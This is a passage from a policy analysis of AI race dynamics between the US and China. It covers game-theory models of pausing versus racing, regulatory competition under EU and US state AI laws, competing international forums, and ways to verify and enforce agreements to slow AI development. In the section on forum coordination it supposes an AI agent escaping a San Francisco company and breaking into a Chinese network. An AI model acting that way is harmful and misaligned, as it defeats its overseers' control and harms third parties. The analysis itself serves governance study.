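A government that considers defeat as bad as a catastrophe has a C of 0, so it races at any of these gaps. Raising C moves states towards a pause, and so does making defeat less terrible. If W falls from 1 to 0.7, two evenly matched states leave Preemption at a C of 0.8 instead of 1.6. More uncertainty about who would win has almost the same effect on that boundary, and it greatly lowers the C needed for Safe Harmony. When σ doubles to 0.2, two evenly matched states each pause whatever the other does once C exceeds 2.2, down from 8.9.

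A lead can make cooperation between the two states easier or harder. At a cost of 6, a lead of 0.1 moves them from Trust to Safe Harmony, which supports Anthropic's hope that a lead makes cooperation easier. At a cost of 3, a lead of 0.2 moves them from Trust to Subversion, and the laggard refuses a pause that it could have accepted if the two were level.

An important assumption in the model favours a moratorium. If both states pause, one of them still gets the full benefits of ASI, and the delay does no harm. A real moratorium could last for decades, which people who expect ASI to cure diseases would count as a heavy loss. The example also gives a state that has stopped work an 18% chance of beating one that has not, although such a state would have little chance in reality.

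Roussel and colleagues chose the 15% risk after looking at surveys of AI researchers, in which 38% to 51% of respondents saw at least a 10% chance of an extremely bad outcome. If racing carried a 5% risk and gave correspondingly less speed, two evenly matched states would stay in Preemption until C reached 2.9. Governments that disagree about the risk could therefore disagree about which game they are in.

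Roussel and colleagues also argue that governments increasingly fear losing control of AI. They cite the 2023 open letter calling for a six-month pause, which more than 30,000 people signed, the Bletchley Declaration, in which 28 countries raised concerns about catastrophic risks, and President Biden's order that developers share safety test results. This is the weakest part of the paper. Trump revoked Biden's order in January 2025, and CAISI's tasks now include international competition. The opinion polls they cite are of Americans, but a moratorium would also require Chinese leaders to fear losing control. The preprint has not been peer reviewed, and two of its authors work for the Future of Life Institute, which organised the open letter and later called for a ban on superintelligence.

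### Leaders, laggards and the size of the gap

*Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022) lets states choose repeatedly, whereas Roussel and colleagues have each state choose once. In each period, a state either deploys a risky military technology or waits to understand it better. A more powerful version is more likely to win the contest but also more likely to cause a disaster that harms both sides. A state's payoff is 0 for winning, −1 for a disaster and −e for losing, where e is enmity and lies between 0 and 1.

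For example, suppose the laggard's rival will win unless the laggard deploys a crude system now, which has a 9% chance of winning and an 11% chance of disaster. If e is the laggard's enmity, waiting is worth −e and deploying is worth −0.11 − 0.8e, so the laggard deploys if e is above 0.55. If the crude system had only a 1% chance of winning, e would have to be above 0.92. A laggard that caught up could deploy an equally powerful system that it understood better, with perhaps a 1% risk of disaster.

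In the full model, a laggard that is moderately hostile, or has little chance of winning, avoids cutting corners until it catches up, so a close race is more dangerous than an unequal one. When enmity is high and the laggard is capable, an unequal race is more dangerous, because the laggard cuts corners while it is behind and becomes more careful when it draws level. The leader may also deploy early to end the contest before the laggard causes a disaster.

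A laggard that is far behind gives up in the model by Stafford and colleagues, but in Subversion it keeps racing however wide the gap becomes, because the small chance of winning reduces its expected gain and its expected harm by the same proportion. The danger still shrinks as the gap widens. With a gap of 0.2, a racing laggard beats a pausing leader 38% of the time, which makes the chance of catastrophe about 6%. With a gap of 0.5, that chance is about 0.4%.

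Export controls could therefore make China more reckless or less so. If they left China far behind, it might drop out of a contest for one particular weapon. But it could become the frustrated but capable laggard that Stafford and colleagues consider most dangerous if the controls kept it slightly behind while making it more hostile. A gap of four to eight months is not enough to tell which case applies, because that also depends on how well a slightly older system works in a conflict. Stafford and colleagues warn against treating the gap as the main thing to adjust, and suggest that reducing enmity may help more. In their model, lower enmity never raises the risk of disaster.

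Better safety technology can raise the overall risk of disaster. In one example with enmity of 0.3, both sides deploy the most powerful version they have if each attempt carries a risk below about 17%. The laggard waits if the risk is between 17% and 20%, and the leader also waits if it is above 20%. Research that cut the risk of each attempt from 21% to 16% could therefore make a disaster more likely. When enmity is higher, states tolerate more danger before they hold back, so safety research is more likely to help. Sharing that research may therefore be most useful between bitter rivals, who are also the least inclined to share it.

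## Competing national laws and international forums

Governments with little chance of building superintelligence first still compete for the companies, investment and jobs that AI brings. One way to win them is to offer more attractive rules. American company law is the standard example of this regulatory competition. A firm can register in Delaware without moving staff or factories there, so states have long competed to offer rules that managers like.

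Strict rules can also spread. David Vogel's *Trading Up* (1995) described a "California effect", named after the state's limits on car exhaust. Carmakers built cleaner cars to keep selling in California, and other states adopted its limits. According to Anu Bradford's *The Brussels Effect* (2020), EU rules can spread when companies apply them worldwide because making one version of a product is cheaper than making two, or when other governments copy them.

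### When rules loosen and when they spread

The most important question is whether a company can escape a rule by moving. If a rule applies only to companies based in a country, they have a reason to leave, which gives the government a reason to relax it. Moving doesn't help a company escape a rule that covers everything sold in the country, because it must still comply to sell there. Its only other options are to give up the market or make a separate product for it.

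Suppose a developer earns 20 in a strict market and 80 everywhere else. Complying costs 5, and maintaining a second version for the strict market costs another 4. If the developer sells the strict version everywhere, it loses 2 in sales outside the strict market. The table shows its earnings in this example and in two variations.

| Developer's choice | Original case | Strict version loses 10 elsewhere | Complying costs 25 |
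|---|---|---|---|
| Strict version everywhere | 93 | 85 | 73 |
| Two versions | 91 | 91 | 71 |
| Leave the strict market | 80 | 80 | 80 |

The rule spreads in the original case, but it stays local if the strict version sells badly elsewhere. If complying costs more than the market is worth, the developer leaves. Bradford adds that the government must want strict rules and have a regulator able to enforce them.

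AI meets these conditions only in part. A developer trains a model once for the whole world, so a rule about how it tests or secures the model protects users everywhere. But the developer can easily switch a product off in one region. In 2024 Meta kept a model that could process images out of the EU, blaming unpredictable regulation. Rules about a developer's internal conduct should therefore spread more easily than rules about what a chatbot may do for its users.

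Companies' threats to leave can influence a government even when leaving would not free them from its laws. In 2024 OpenAI warned that a California safety bill, SB 1047, would lead engineers and entrepreneurs to leave the state. Scott Wiener, who wrote the bill, replied that it also applied to companies headquartered outside California. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it, but his stated reason was that it singled out large models instead of risky uses, so the veto is only weak evidence that the threat worked.

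### Europe's delay and Britain's missing bill

In the summer of 2026, the EU postponed one part of its AI Act as it began to enforce another. The National Law Review reported that a package of amendments called the Omnibus took effect on 27 July. It delayed the duties for high-risk uses, such as software that screens job applicants, from August 2026 to December 2027. Similar duties for AI inside regulated products, such as medical devices, moved from August 2027 to August 2028. The Omnibus also added bans on AI-generated intimate imagery and child sexual abuse material, which took effect on 2 December 2026.

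On 2 August, six days after the Omnibus took effect, the European Commission gained the power to enforce the Act against developers of general-purpose models. These developers must document their models for regulators and publish summaries of their training data, and the Commission's AI Office looks most closely at models that could cause large-scale harm, according to Business Today's *EU's AI Act goes live*. Fines can reach 3% of worldwide annual sales or €15 million, whichever is higher. Models already on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply. The Omnibus delay therefore mainly helped companies that use AI or build it into products, while frontier developers came under stricter supervision.

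The delay is partly due to unfinished standards. European standards bodies were supposed to specify in 2025 what companies had to do to comply, but the work ran into 2026. Without the standards, a hospital supplier would have had to redesign its software while guessing what regulators would accept. The Commission's original proposal tied the start of the duties to the completion of the standards, with a final deadline. The final law kept only fixed dates, so the duties will not begin sooner even if the standards are finished early.

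Lobbying probably played a part too. In July 2025 more than 40 European chief executives, including those of Airbus, ASML and Mistral, asked for a two-year pause. The Commission quickly refused, but proposed a delay in November. The standards had fallen further behind schedule by then, so the timing does not prove that the executives' request led to the proposal.

Some arguments for the delay cited rivalry with other economies. Mario Draghi's 2024 report on European competitiveness, which the Commission had requested, listed heavy regulation among the reasons Europe lagged behind the United States and China in technology, and in September 2025 he called for a pause in the high-risk rules. But the fear was mostly that European businesses would adopt AI too slowly or pay too much for it. Moving abroad would not free them from the duties, which cover AI sold or used in the EU wherever its maker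 is based. The Omnibus is therefore poor evidence of regulatory competition in the strict sense, although rivalry made a delay easier to defend. If the EU postponed the duties again after the standards were finished, rivalry or lobbying would be the more likely cause.

Britain is a clearer case. Labour's 2024 manifesto promised binding rules for the few companies developing the most powerful models. The Guardian reported in February 2025 that ministers had postponed a bill because they wanted to align with the Trump administration and feared that regulation would make Britain less attractive to AI companies. This motive is almost exactly what the theory predicts, but the report relied on unnamed sources. Ministers later said they wanted a broader bill that also covered copyright, which gave them another reason to wait. A government update of 7 September 2026 still listed no frontier AI bill.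 A week later, Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights called for a comprehensive law and a single regulator.

### Washington against the states

Most of the pressure to loosen American states' AI laws has come from the federal government, rather than from states competing to attract developers. A 2025 budget bill included a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws, but the Senate voted 99 to 1 that July to remove it. In December Trump signed an executive order directing a Justice Department task force to challenge state AI laws in court. The order also barred states with "onerous" AI laws from some federal broadband money, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026).

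Two further attempts followed in 2026. In March the White House asked Congress for a "minimally burdensome national standard". In July the Federal Trade Commission sought comment on a policy statement under which federal regulation would override conflicting parts of state laws like Colorado's. None of these measures is a statute. The Electronic Privacy Information Center argues that neither the president nor an agency can erase state law, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI Laws* (2026).

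The pressure has still had some effect. A Utah bill would have required large developers to publish safety plans and report incidents within 15 days, and it passed a House committee without dissent. Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026) reports that in February the White House told a Republican leader in the state Senate that it was "categorically opposed" to the bill, which then died. The bill's Republican author, Doug Fiefia, later defeated a sitting senator in a primary, so his party's voters do not seem to have held the bill against him. He plans to bring it back.

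Colorado passed a law in 2024 to prevent discrimination by AI in decisions such as hiring. Musk's xAI and the Justice Department both sued. Before any court ruled, Governor Jared Polis signed a replacement in May 2026 that relies on notices to the people affected. Competition for firms may have contributed, since Polis had worried from the start that the law would hurt the state's technology industry. But the lawsuits are a simpler explanation for the timing.

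Even companies that don't seek lower standards have a reason to want one national rule, because state laws are numerous and can make conflicting demands. The Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA), a trade group, counted 1,134 state AI bills in 2025, of which 131 became law. In *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* (Keith, 2026), CCIA president Matt Schruers points to laws that require a service to check a user's age while limiting the personal data it may collect to do so. The group also estimates that overriding state laws would save the federal government about $600 billion through 2035. That estimate deserves much less weight, because about $561 billion of it is extra tax revenue that CCIA, using its own assumptions, expects from faster adoption of AI.

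A national law can be a ceiling or a floor. A ceiling bars states from setting stricter rules than Congress, so a California effect cannot begin inside the United States. A floor lets states exceed the national rule but not undercut it. In June, Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) described a House proposal for a temporary ceiling. Less than two weeks later, 203 state lawmakers from 42 states signed a letter against a three-year freeze. "Three years is a lifetime in AI," Fiefia, one of the signers, told the panel that Keith covered.

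The leading House bill has since moved from limiting state rules towards setting a minimum that states can exceed. Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced the FRONTIER Act in July. It covers developers that train models with more than 10^26 computing operations. As introduced, it would have stopped states from adding duties on risk disclosure, outside audits and incident reporting. On 19 November Trahan published an outline of a new version that would let more protective state laws stand. According to Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026), in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, the new version would also require disclosure and audits of recursive self-improvement, and Obernolte has not agreed to the changes.

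Democrats will control both houses of Congress from January, with at least 259 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate. Overriding a veto takes 290 votes in a full House and 67 in the Senate. A federal law setting minimum standards for AI would therefore need many Republican votes or the signature of President Trump, whose administration has spent a year seeking a federal limit on how strict state AI rules can be.

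### Where rules have tightened

Newsom signed a narrower bill, SB 53, a year after vetoing SB 1047. Since January 2026 it has required large frontier developers to publish how they manage catastrophic risks and to report serious safety incidents, usually within 15 days. It also protects employees who raise concerns. New York's legislature passed the RAISE Act in June 2025, before Newsom signed SB 53, but the state's governor signed it only that December, after lawmakers agreed to changes that brought it close to California's law. The final version drops a ban on releasing models that pose an unreasonable risk of severe harm, but it gives developers only 72 hours to report an incident. The Act takes effect on 1 January 2027, and WXXI News reported that developers must register from November 2026.

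New York's borrowing from California is a modest example of the California effect. It spread a duty to disclose, which costs developers little compared with the value of access to the American market. Both states dropped the costlier obligations before their laws took effect. An Illinois law in force since January 2026 tightened the rules differently, by forbidding employers to use AI in ways that discriminate against workers. Employers cannot avoid it by buying from a developer in another state, because the law applies based on where the worker's job is.

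European rules have spread unevenly. South Korea's AI law, in force since January 2026, resembles the EU's in placing extra duties on high-impact uses. Colorado's original law did too, but the state has since retreated from that approach. When the EU published a voluntary code in 2025 to help developers comply with its AI Act, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed it. Meta refused, and xAI accepted only the chapter on safety and security. A company that writes one safety policy for regulators in Brussels and Sacramento has little reason to follow a different one elsewhere, but outsiders cannot tell how much the laws have changed its conduct.

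The EU's rules are harder to ignore than California's because the penalties are larger. California can fine a developer at most $1 million per violation, while the EU can fine it up to 3% of annual sales, or $600 million for a developer with sales of $20 billion. The Commission had only four months to use its powers between August and December, which is too short a time to tell whether it will impose fines that large.

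Governments have added disclosure duties for frontier developers while delaying or weakening duties that would cost more or affect many domestic businesses, so the national laws do not fit a simple race to the bottom. Separate national laws are still limited in what they can achieve, since none of them requires a developer to slow down, which is the duty most likely to make it fall behind a foreign rival.

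### How international rule-making split

A duty to slow down would have to cover several countries, and no single forum has both the members and the authority to impose one. The British government began a series of AI summits at Bletchley Park in November 2023, where the United States and China both signed a declaration on the risks of advanced AI. China did not sign the ministers' statement at the next summit, in Seoul in May 2024. At the Paris summit in February 2025, about 60 countries, including China, signed a statement on inclusive and sustainable AI, but the United States and Britain declined. Vice President JD Vance warned at the summit that excessive regulation could kill the industry. British officials said the statement did too little on national security and lacked practical detail.

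More than 80 countries, including all three, endorsed the declaration from the New Delhi summit in February 2026, but it set no binding limits. Agreement had widened as the summits broadened their focus from the dangers of frontier models to economic growth and access to the technology. Endorsement of such a text is little indication of whether the same governments would accept limits.

The Seoul summit also produced commitments from companies. Sixteen developers, later joined by four more, promised to publish safety policies and not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep severe risks below limits they set themselves. Zhipu signed, but DeepSeek, Alibaba and Moonshot did not. In February 2026, when Anthropic gave up its own pledge to pause, no institution had the authority to rule on whether it had broken the Seoul promise.

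The United Nations has addressed AI through two new bodies. One is a scientific panel of 40 experts who assess evidence on AI. The General Assembly appointed them in February 2026 by 117 votes to 2, with the United States voting against. The other is the Global Dialogue on AI Governance, which is open to all member states and first met in July. Magliveras (2026), a professor of international law, notes that neither body can make binding law and that nobody at the UN is discussing an AI treaty.

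The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation of 46 countries that is separate from the EU, opened a binding treaty on AI for signature in September 2024. The ENSURED research project describes it as a mixture of binding commitments and compromises made to reach consensus. The treaty excludes national defence, and each country can choose how to apply its principles to private companies. It could therefore require a country to protect people from unfair automated decisions without requiring it to regulate how companies train frontier models.

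Even that treaty is not yet in force. It needs five ratifications, at least three of them from Council of Europe members. Portfolio's *Aláírni könnyű, betartani már nehezebb* (2026) reports that by September 2026 only the EU had ratified it, although the United States, Britain, Canada and Japan had signed. The treaty cannot take effect until at least three months after the fifth ratification, so the earliest possible date was January 2027. Portfolio cites the lawyer Mujib Jimoh, who calls it "expressive hard law", meaning that governments gain a reputation for supporting binding rules before the rules restrict them much. Signing still legally obliges governments not to defeat the treaty's purpose while they decide whether to ratify. Ordinary delays in parliaments and ministries may explain the slow progress as well as any fear of falling behind could.

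### China's organisation and the talks with Washington

China proposed its World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO) in 2025, and 29 countries signed the founding agreement in Shanghai on 16 July 2026. The Business Times' *The real purpose of Waico, China's AI club* points out that no member of the G7 or the EU was among them. Thirty-eight countries have now signed, including Iran and Vietnam. China was the first to ratify the agreement, according to La Verità's *La Cina vuole dettare le regole dell'intelligenza artificiale*.

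WAICO needed only three ratifications to start work. It held its first summit in Beijing in November. The Russian business site Klerk reports that the agreement took effect on 26 November, but Russia accepted it that same day, so the date may apply only to Russia.

The agreement restricts WAICO to civilian AI and lists tasks such as sharing technology and coordinating standards, but it sets no limits on AI development. Its Council tries to decide by consensus. If consensus fails, it can decide by a two-thirds majority of members present and voting, with a quorum of two-thirds of all members. If all 38 signatories joined, 26 would make a quorum and 18 votes could carry a decision. Magliveras thinks WAICO could eventually produce binding principles, but members can leave with a year's notice, and its only organs, the Council and a secretariat, have no power to inspect. A post on Völkerrechtsblog,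 an international law blog, proposes a much stronger WAICO with authority to harmonise safety standards.

WAICO's members have so far shown more interest in gaining access to AI than in restraining its development. Tehran Times' *Iran proposes WAICO to establish specialized department on AI ethics* reports that at the Beijing summit, Iran proposed a department for AI ethics but also called for affordable access to computing power and models. The organisation could still help with safety, since countries that depend on Chinese models could ask Beijing for better safety information about them. However, these countries are unlikely to make Chinese developers slow down when their main aim is to get the technology sooner.

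China's ambassador in Washington invited the United States to join WAICO before the APEC summit in Shenzhen in November. UA.News' *China calls on US to join Waico ahead of APEC summit* reports that observers see WAICO as a competitor to Pax Silica, an American initiative to keep AI and chip supply chains secure from China.

Washington and Beijing have nevertheless opened a channel between themselves. On 25 September the White House announced a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" and a line for reporting incidents. The Chinese text calls the dialogue the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue" (both passages are quoted in ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI*, 2026). The difference in name reflects Trump's dislike of the term "artificial intelligence" and seems harmless. A disagreement about which events to report would matter more, and neither announcement defined an incident.

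By November the agenda was slightly more specific. The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reports that Bessent expected the two countries to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release. After Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November, the Chinese news agency Xinhua reported only that Xi had called for cooperation to keep AI under human control, according to Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026). Bessent's account of the meeting is compatible with Xinhua's but also includes a commitment about military decisions.

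The White House Accord on Super Intelligence is narrower in another way, because it covers only American companies. Trump signed it on 29 September with the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI. It calls for internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee at each company. The Associated Press reported that it lets the companies police themselves. Trump called it "morally binding", but it has no legal force. Because the main American frontier developers all signed, a company that hires an auditor can expect its domestic competitors to do the same, but it has no such assurance about Chinese developers.

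The position of each forum at the start of December 2026 was as follows:

| Forum | Members | Subject | Legal force | Checking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI summits | 28 countries and the EU at Bletchley; more than 80 countries in New Delhi | Safety at first, later also growth and access | None | None |
| Seoul company commitments | 20 companies, including Zhipu | Safety policies for frontier models | None | Companies report on themselves |
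| UN scientific panel | 40 experts | Evidence on AI's risks and benefits | Advisory | No power to check compliance |
| UN Global Dialogue | All UN members | Discussion of AI governance | None | None |
| Council of Europe convention | Open to members and other countries; one ratification by September | Human rights, democracy and the rule of law | Binding on parties, but not yet in force | Reports to a conference of parties that does not yet exist |
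| WAICO | 38 signatories, including China and Russia | Civilian AI cooperation, access and standards | A treaty that creates an organisation but no limits on AI | No power to inspect |
| US-China dialogue | Two governments | Risks, benefits, testing methods and incidents | Political agreement only | Each side reports its own incidents |
| White House Accord | US president and six companies | Companies' internal controls | Voluntary | Outside auditors, with no legal penalty |

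The United States and China both take part in the summits, the UN bodies and a bilateral dialogue, none of which can impose rules. The Council of Europe's convention would bind its parties, but China did not help draft it, and it was not written to control an AI race.

### Forum shopping

With so many forums, a government can choose the one most likely to give it the result it wants, a practice called forum shopping. The United States voted against the UN panel and rejects "globalist regulation", but accepts talks with China, where it can refuse any proposal. China prefers forums where developing countries have a strong voice. The Daily Jagran's *Trump Claims US Leads In 'Superintelligence', Xi Advocates 'AI For All'* (2026) reports that Xi said in July that AI should not be "a solo performance by a single country". However, the organisation headquartered in Shanghai does not yet include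 China's main rival, the United States.

Forum shopping weakens shared rules when a party can use a lenient forum to avoid a strict one. Suppose one group of countries required inspections of large training runs and another required only an annual report. A country that wanted to outpace its rivals could join the second group and still claim to be cooperating. Powerful countries gain most from this because others need them to take part, while a small country may lack the diplomats to follow every set of talks. Similarly, an American developer that dislikes a state law can ask for a weaker federal one, or argue that a voluntary accord makes a law unnecessary.

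At present, though, no AI forum has strict rules for anyone to avoid. The split among forums is therefore better understood as a result of disagreement than as its cause. Merging WAICO with the UN Dialogue would not make the United States accept limits it already rejects. The split would do harm later if governments became willing to accept a binding rule but had invested too much in rival organisations to agree on where to write it.

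*Should Artificial Intelligence Governance be Centralised?* (Cihon, Maas and Kemp, 2020) compares a single central body with several separate forums. A central body could coordinate policy and be harder to bypass, but it might take years to create and then adapt slowly. It would also have to choose between strict rules with few members and weak rules with many. Having several forums can avoid that choice, since two governments can discuss military AI in one while 190 discuss access to AI in another. If talks in one forum collapse, the others can continue.

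In climate policy, for example, governments agreed in 2016 to phase down hydrofluorocarbons, a group of powerful greenhouse gases, through the treaty that protects the ozone layer. That treaty already had experts, funding for poorer countries and experience with the industry, so governments did not have to wait for the main UN climate talks to settle the matter. The comparison with AI is limited because a few companies made the chemicals, substitutes were available, and no government expected the gases to give it a military advantage.

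International forums on AI would be most useful if each took on a task that suits its members. The UN panel can assess dangers without asking anyone to accept a limit, and the US and China can use their bilateral channel to share warnings that neither would want to give 190 other governments. But this work has to be coordinated. California allows 15 days to report most serious incidents and New York allows 72 hours, while the US-China channel has no published deadline or definition of an incident. If an AI agent escaped from a company in San Francisco and broke into a Chinese network, the incident might therefore be reported in two American states before anyone was clearly obliged to tell Beijing.

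## Why promises to slow down are hard to make binding

A developer or government that promised to slow down but secretly kept going could gain a lead over everyone who complied. Such a promise therefore has to be more reliable than an incident report, which is only as reliable as whoever files it. Rivals can trust the promise only if they would detect a breach in time and could make the violator regret it. Competing companies may also break antitrust law by agreeing to limit what they develop.

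### What outsiders can see

Training a frontier model takes a lot of equipment. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025), a working paper from the research institute RAND, studies ways to check rules on projects that use thousands of advanced chips for several months. The chips can be counted, and satellite images can help find the buildings that house them because those buildings need so much power and cooling. A government could try to hide a project by building underground or underwater, or by spreading the work over many small sites, but it would then need more builders and suppliers, any of whom might reveal the project.

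The purpose of a computation is much harder to see. Measurements of power use may show whether a data centre is training a model or serving users, so Aditya Sinha slightly overstates the problem in arguing in The New Indian Express that nobody standing outside can tell the two apart. But these measurements cannot show whether the training breaks a rule. Better algorithms and unreleased models are even harder to detect. A new training method may take up a few pages of code, a finished model fits on a few storage drives, and testing a company's public products reveals neither.

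### Why a limit on computing power wears out

Chips are easier to count than ideas, so a treaty might limit the number of operations in a training run. Suppose two countries ban runs of more than 10^26 operations, the size at which the proposed FRONTIER Act would begin to apply. Nvidia's H100, a widely used AI chip, performs roughly 4 × 10^14 operations a second in practice, so the largest legal run would occupy about 32,000 H100s for 90 days.

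Better algorithms then let a developer reach the same performance with fewer operations. Anson Ho and colleagues estimated in *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* (2024) that the computing power needed for a given level of performance halves about every eight months. At that rate, a developer could soon match the largest model allowed at the start with far less equipment. The last column assumes 1.4 kilowatts per chip, including servers and cooling.

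| Years after the ban | Operations needed for the same model | H100 chips running for 90 days | Power |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10^26 | 32,000 | 45 megawatts |
| 2 | 1.25 × 10^25 | 4,000 | 5.6 megawatts |
| 4 | 1.6 × 10^24 | 500 | 0.7 megawatts |

If the limit stayed at 10^26, a legal run after two years would be equivalent to one eight times as large at the start. The two countries could keep lowering the limit, but after four years they would have to detect runs using only 500 chips, too few for most of the checks Baker and colleagues describe. It is uncertain how quickly the compute needed will fall. If it halved every 14 months, the slow end of Ho and colleagues' range, the same model would still need about 3,000 chips after four years. Faster chips would reduce that number further.

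Baker and colleagues conclude that verification probably cannot keep a particular capability out of reach forever. It can allow monitoring of the newest models while others prepare defences against them. Governments that needed more time could also restrict chip manufacturing or large experiments on algorithms, at a higher cost.

### Checking chips, buildings and computations

Inspectors have to check whether owners have described their declared computing power accurately and whether they have hidden any. A cheat will choose whichever deception is less likely to be caught. If inspectors would catch 95% of false declarations but only 30% of hidden data centres, their chance of catching a determined cheat is about 30%. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) similarly divides verification into locating computing power, ruling out large training runs on known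 chips, and confirming that test results are authentic.

A chip register would record the owner and location of every advanced chip from manufacture to destruction, and inspectors would check a random sample. This is the most direct way to look for hidden data centres and needs little new technology, but it would have to cover the millions of chips already in use and every factory that makes new ones. Baker and colleagues cite an estimate that Nvidia shipped nearly 4 million data-centre chips in 2023. The 4,000 chips that would be enough after two years in the example are 0.1% of that number. The alleged diversion of $2.5 billion of servers to China suggests how many can go missing even when a government is trying to control them.

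Inspectors on site could count chips, install cameras and compare a building with its plans to rule out hidden rooms. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) already uses methods like these at nuclear facilities, so they are well tested. They can confirm that chips are where they should be, but can't show what the chips are doing.

Inspectors could check the computation itself if a developer handed over its code, its data and copies of the model saved at different stages of training. They would repeat randomly chosen segments of the training on chips they trusted and see whether they got nearly the same result. This could expose a developer that trained a forbidden model and described it as something else. But a developer might be able to forge the records, and researchers do not yet have a complete set of tests for forgeries.

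Records also omit whatever the developer chose not to declare. Power meters and other sensors could help by estimating how much computing the chips did in total. But if that estimate could be wrong by 10%, an undeclared run on 32,000 chips could go undetected in a data centre with 320,000. Devices that read the data passing between chips would reveal more, but the strongest version would require manufacturers to redesign the hardware around the chips. In July 2025, Baker and colleagues expected that a cheat could evade both methods until researchers made substantial progress.

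The chips could also keep records. Some have security features that can help certify which code and data produced a model, and Britain's AI Security Institute has used such features in a pilot with Anthropic to run safety tests confidentially. Under a treaty, these features would have to withstand tampering by a government that owned the chips and could take them apart. That may be difficult, since in 2020 a graduate student with a laptop broke a certified security component made by Intel. If today's AI chips proved insecure, replacing 4 million of them at $30,000 each would cost $120 billion.

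The checks closest to being ready rely on people. Governments could protect and reward whistleblowers, interview staff, and spy, as they already do. OpenAI's paper on GPT-4 lists 287 contributors and Google's paper on Gemini lists 1,254, and it is hard to keep so many people quiet. A government that meant to cheat would pick a much smaller group and watch it closely. As AI does more of the research and development, the case for limiting it grows stronger, but fewer people may be able to report a breach. According to Tech Trenches, Anthropic's own index shows Claude leading 26% of the company's AI research and development, up from under 1% in February.

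Embedded evaluators can see unreleased models and new research methods, which counting chips would not reveal. METR worked inside Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October 2026. It reported that capability on well-specified tasks was improving about twice as fast as before, and that about 80% of the speed-up probably came from Anthropic's own use of AI. But its estimate of the speed-up ranged from 1.3 to 3 times, so a rule capping it at 2 would be almost impossible to enforce with this measurement. This supports Sinha's complaint that a speed limit on self-improvement needs "a speedometer nobody has built".

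Anthropic also redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Sinha contrasts bank examiners, who work for the regulator, with AI evaluators, who are invited by the company and whose reports it has some power to redact. Even so, an evaluator with good access could confirm when a training run began, which no outsider can do for Anthropic's current delay.

### What inspectors could take home

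A company that gives METR access might not give it to inspectors who report to a rival government. Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman explain in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (2020) how this reluctance prevents agreements that would save both sides the cost of an arms race. Inspections have to reveal enough to prove that a state is complying, but that information may also help its rival attack it or exploit its weaknesses. If the least intrusive inspection that would convince the rival still reveals more than the state can safely allow, the two sides reach no agreement, even if both would have complied with one.

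The danger of inspecting AI development depends on what inspectors need to see. Disclosing the locations of data centres would help an enemy choose targets, but this may be tolerable, since the United States and the Soviet Union told each other where their nuclear bases were. The contents of a data centre are far more sensitive. To confirm that a training run was legal, inspectors may have to examine the model, its data and its code. Unlike a missile, a model can be copied and taken away, and the copy works as well as the original. If China is four to eight months behind, one stolen model could wipe out the American lead. China has less to lose from theft, but inspections might show Washington exactly how far behind China is and which shortages hurt it most.

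Baker and colleagues hope to ease this problem with technology that would let inspectors check a claim without seeing the underlying material. A developer would send its encrypted model to a secure group of chips, where inspectors would run a test and receive little more than a "pass" or "fail". An inspection could then prove more while exposing less, which is what is needed if Coe and Vaynman are right.

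Much of the distrust would then shift to the equipment. The inspected state would worry that a monitoring device contained a hidden transmitter or a means of sabotage, and the inspecting state would worry that its rival had rigged the device to report false results. The two states could agree on a simple public design, watch each other build the devices, and take random samples apart to check them. This is plausible for a power meter but much harder for an advanced chip.

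### Punishing a cheat in time

A regulator could fine a company that broke a binding limit, but the fine has to be large enough to account for breaches that go undetected. If a company has a one-in-four chance of getting caught, only a fine of more than four times its gain would deter it. At those odds, the EU's maximum fine of 3% of annual sales deters only breaches worth less than three days' sales. The European Commission can also order a developer to withdraw a model, which is a much stronger threat.

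Developers could instead bind themselves by contract. *Coordinated pausing* (Alaga and Schuett, 2023) proposes that when one developer's model fails a test for dangerous capabilities, all developers stop work on similar models until they have dealt with the danger. A company that signed a binding promise to run such tests could be liable for skipping them. But a court would not enforce a promise to stop development if the promise violated antitrust law.

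No court can compel the United States or China to keep a promise to slow AI development. In the nuclear system, the IAEA refers apparent cheating to member states, mainly through the UN Security Council, where both countries have a veto. Each would therefore have to punish the other itself. Baker and colleagues list options ranging from abandoning the limits in return, to sanctions and export controls, to cyber or military attacks. Abandoning the limits is fast and believable, but it ends the agreement. Export controls work slowly because the cheating country keeps the chips it already has. The United States also has less left to threaten because it already withholds the best chips from China. It could regain that threat by relaxing its controls as part of an agreement and restoring them if China broke it.

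Governments will also hesitate when the evidence is ambiguous, with good reason. If each monthly check had a 5% chance of wrongly flagging a compliant state, and the errors were independent, the state would have a 46% chance of being wrongly flagged at least once in a year. Baker and colleagues suggest responding in steps, starting with a request for clarification, then closer inspection, a temporary shutdown of some chips, and partial penalties. This would make a mistake less likely to destroy the agreement, but it would also give a state that was really cheating more time at every step.

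That time is valuable because a lead gained by cheating lasts after the cheating stops. Suppose two countries agree to develop AI at half speed, and one secretly works at full speed for eight months, putting it ahead by four months of full-speed work. If the other country then switches to full speed, the gap stays the same. If AI is doubling the speed of research every year, the country that complied stays the same number of months behind, but the difference in capability doubles each year. This is why a long enough detection lag makes the agreement collapse in Fudenberg and Koh's model.

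A breach would also be hard to reverse. Inspectors can watch a country destroy a missile, but nobody can prove that a developer has deleted every copy of a model, and its researchers would still know what they had learned. The other side could demand that the violator pause until the two were level again, but the government that had just broken its word would have to cooperate, and it could refuse if it had a decisive military advantage.

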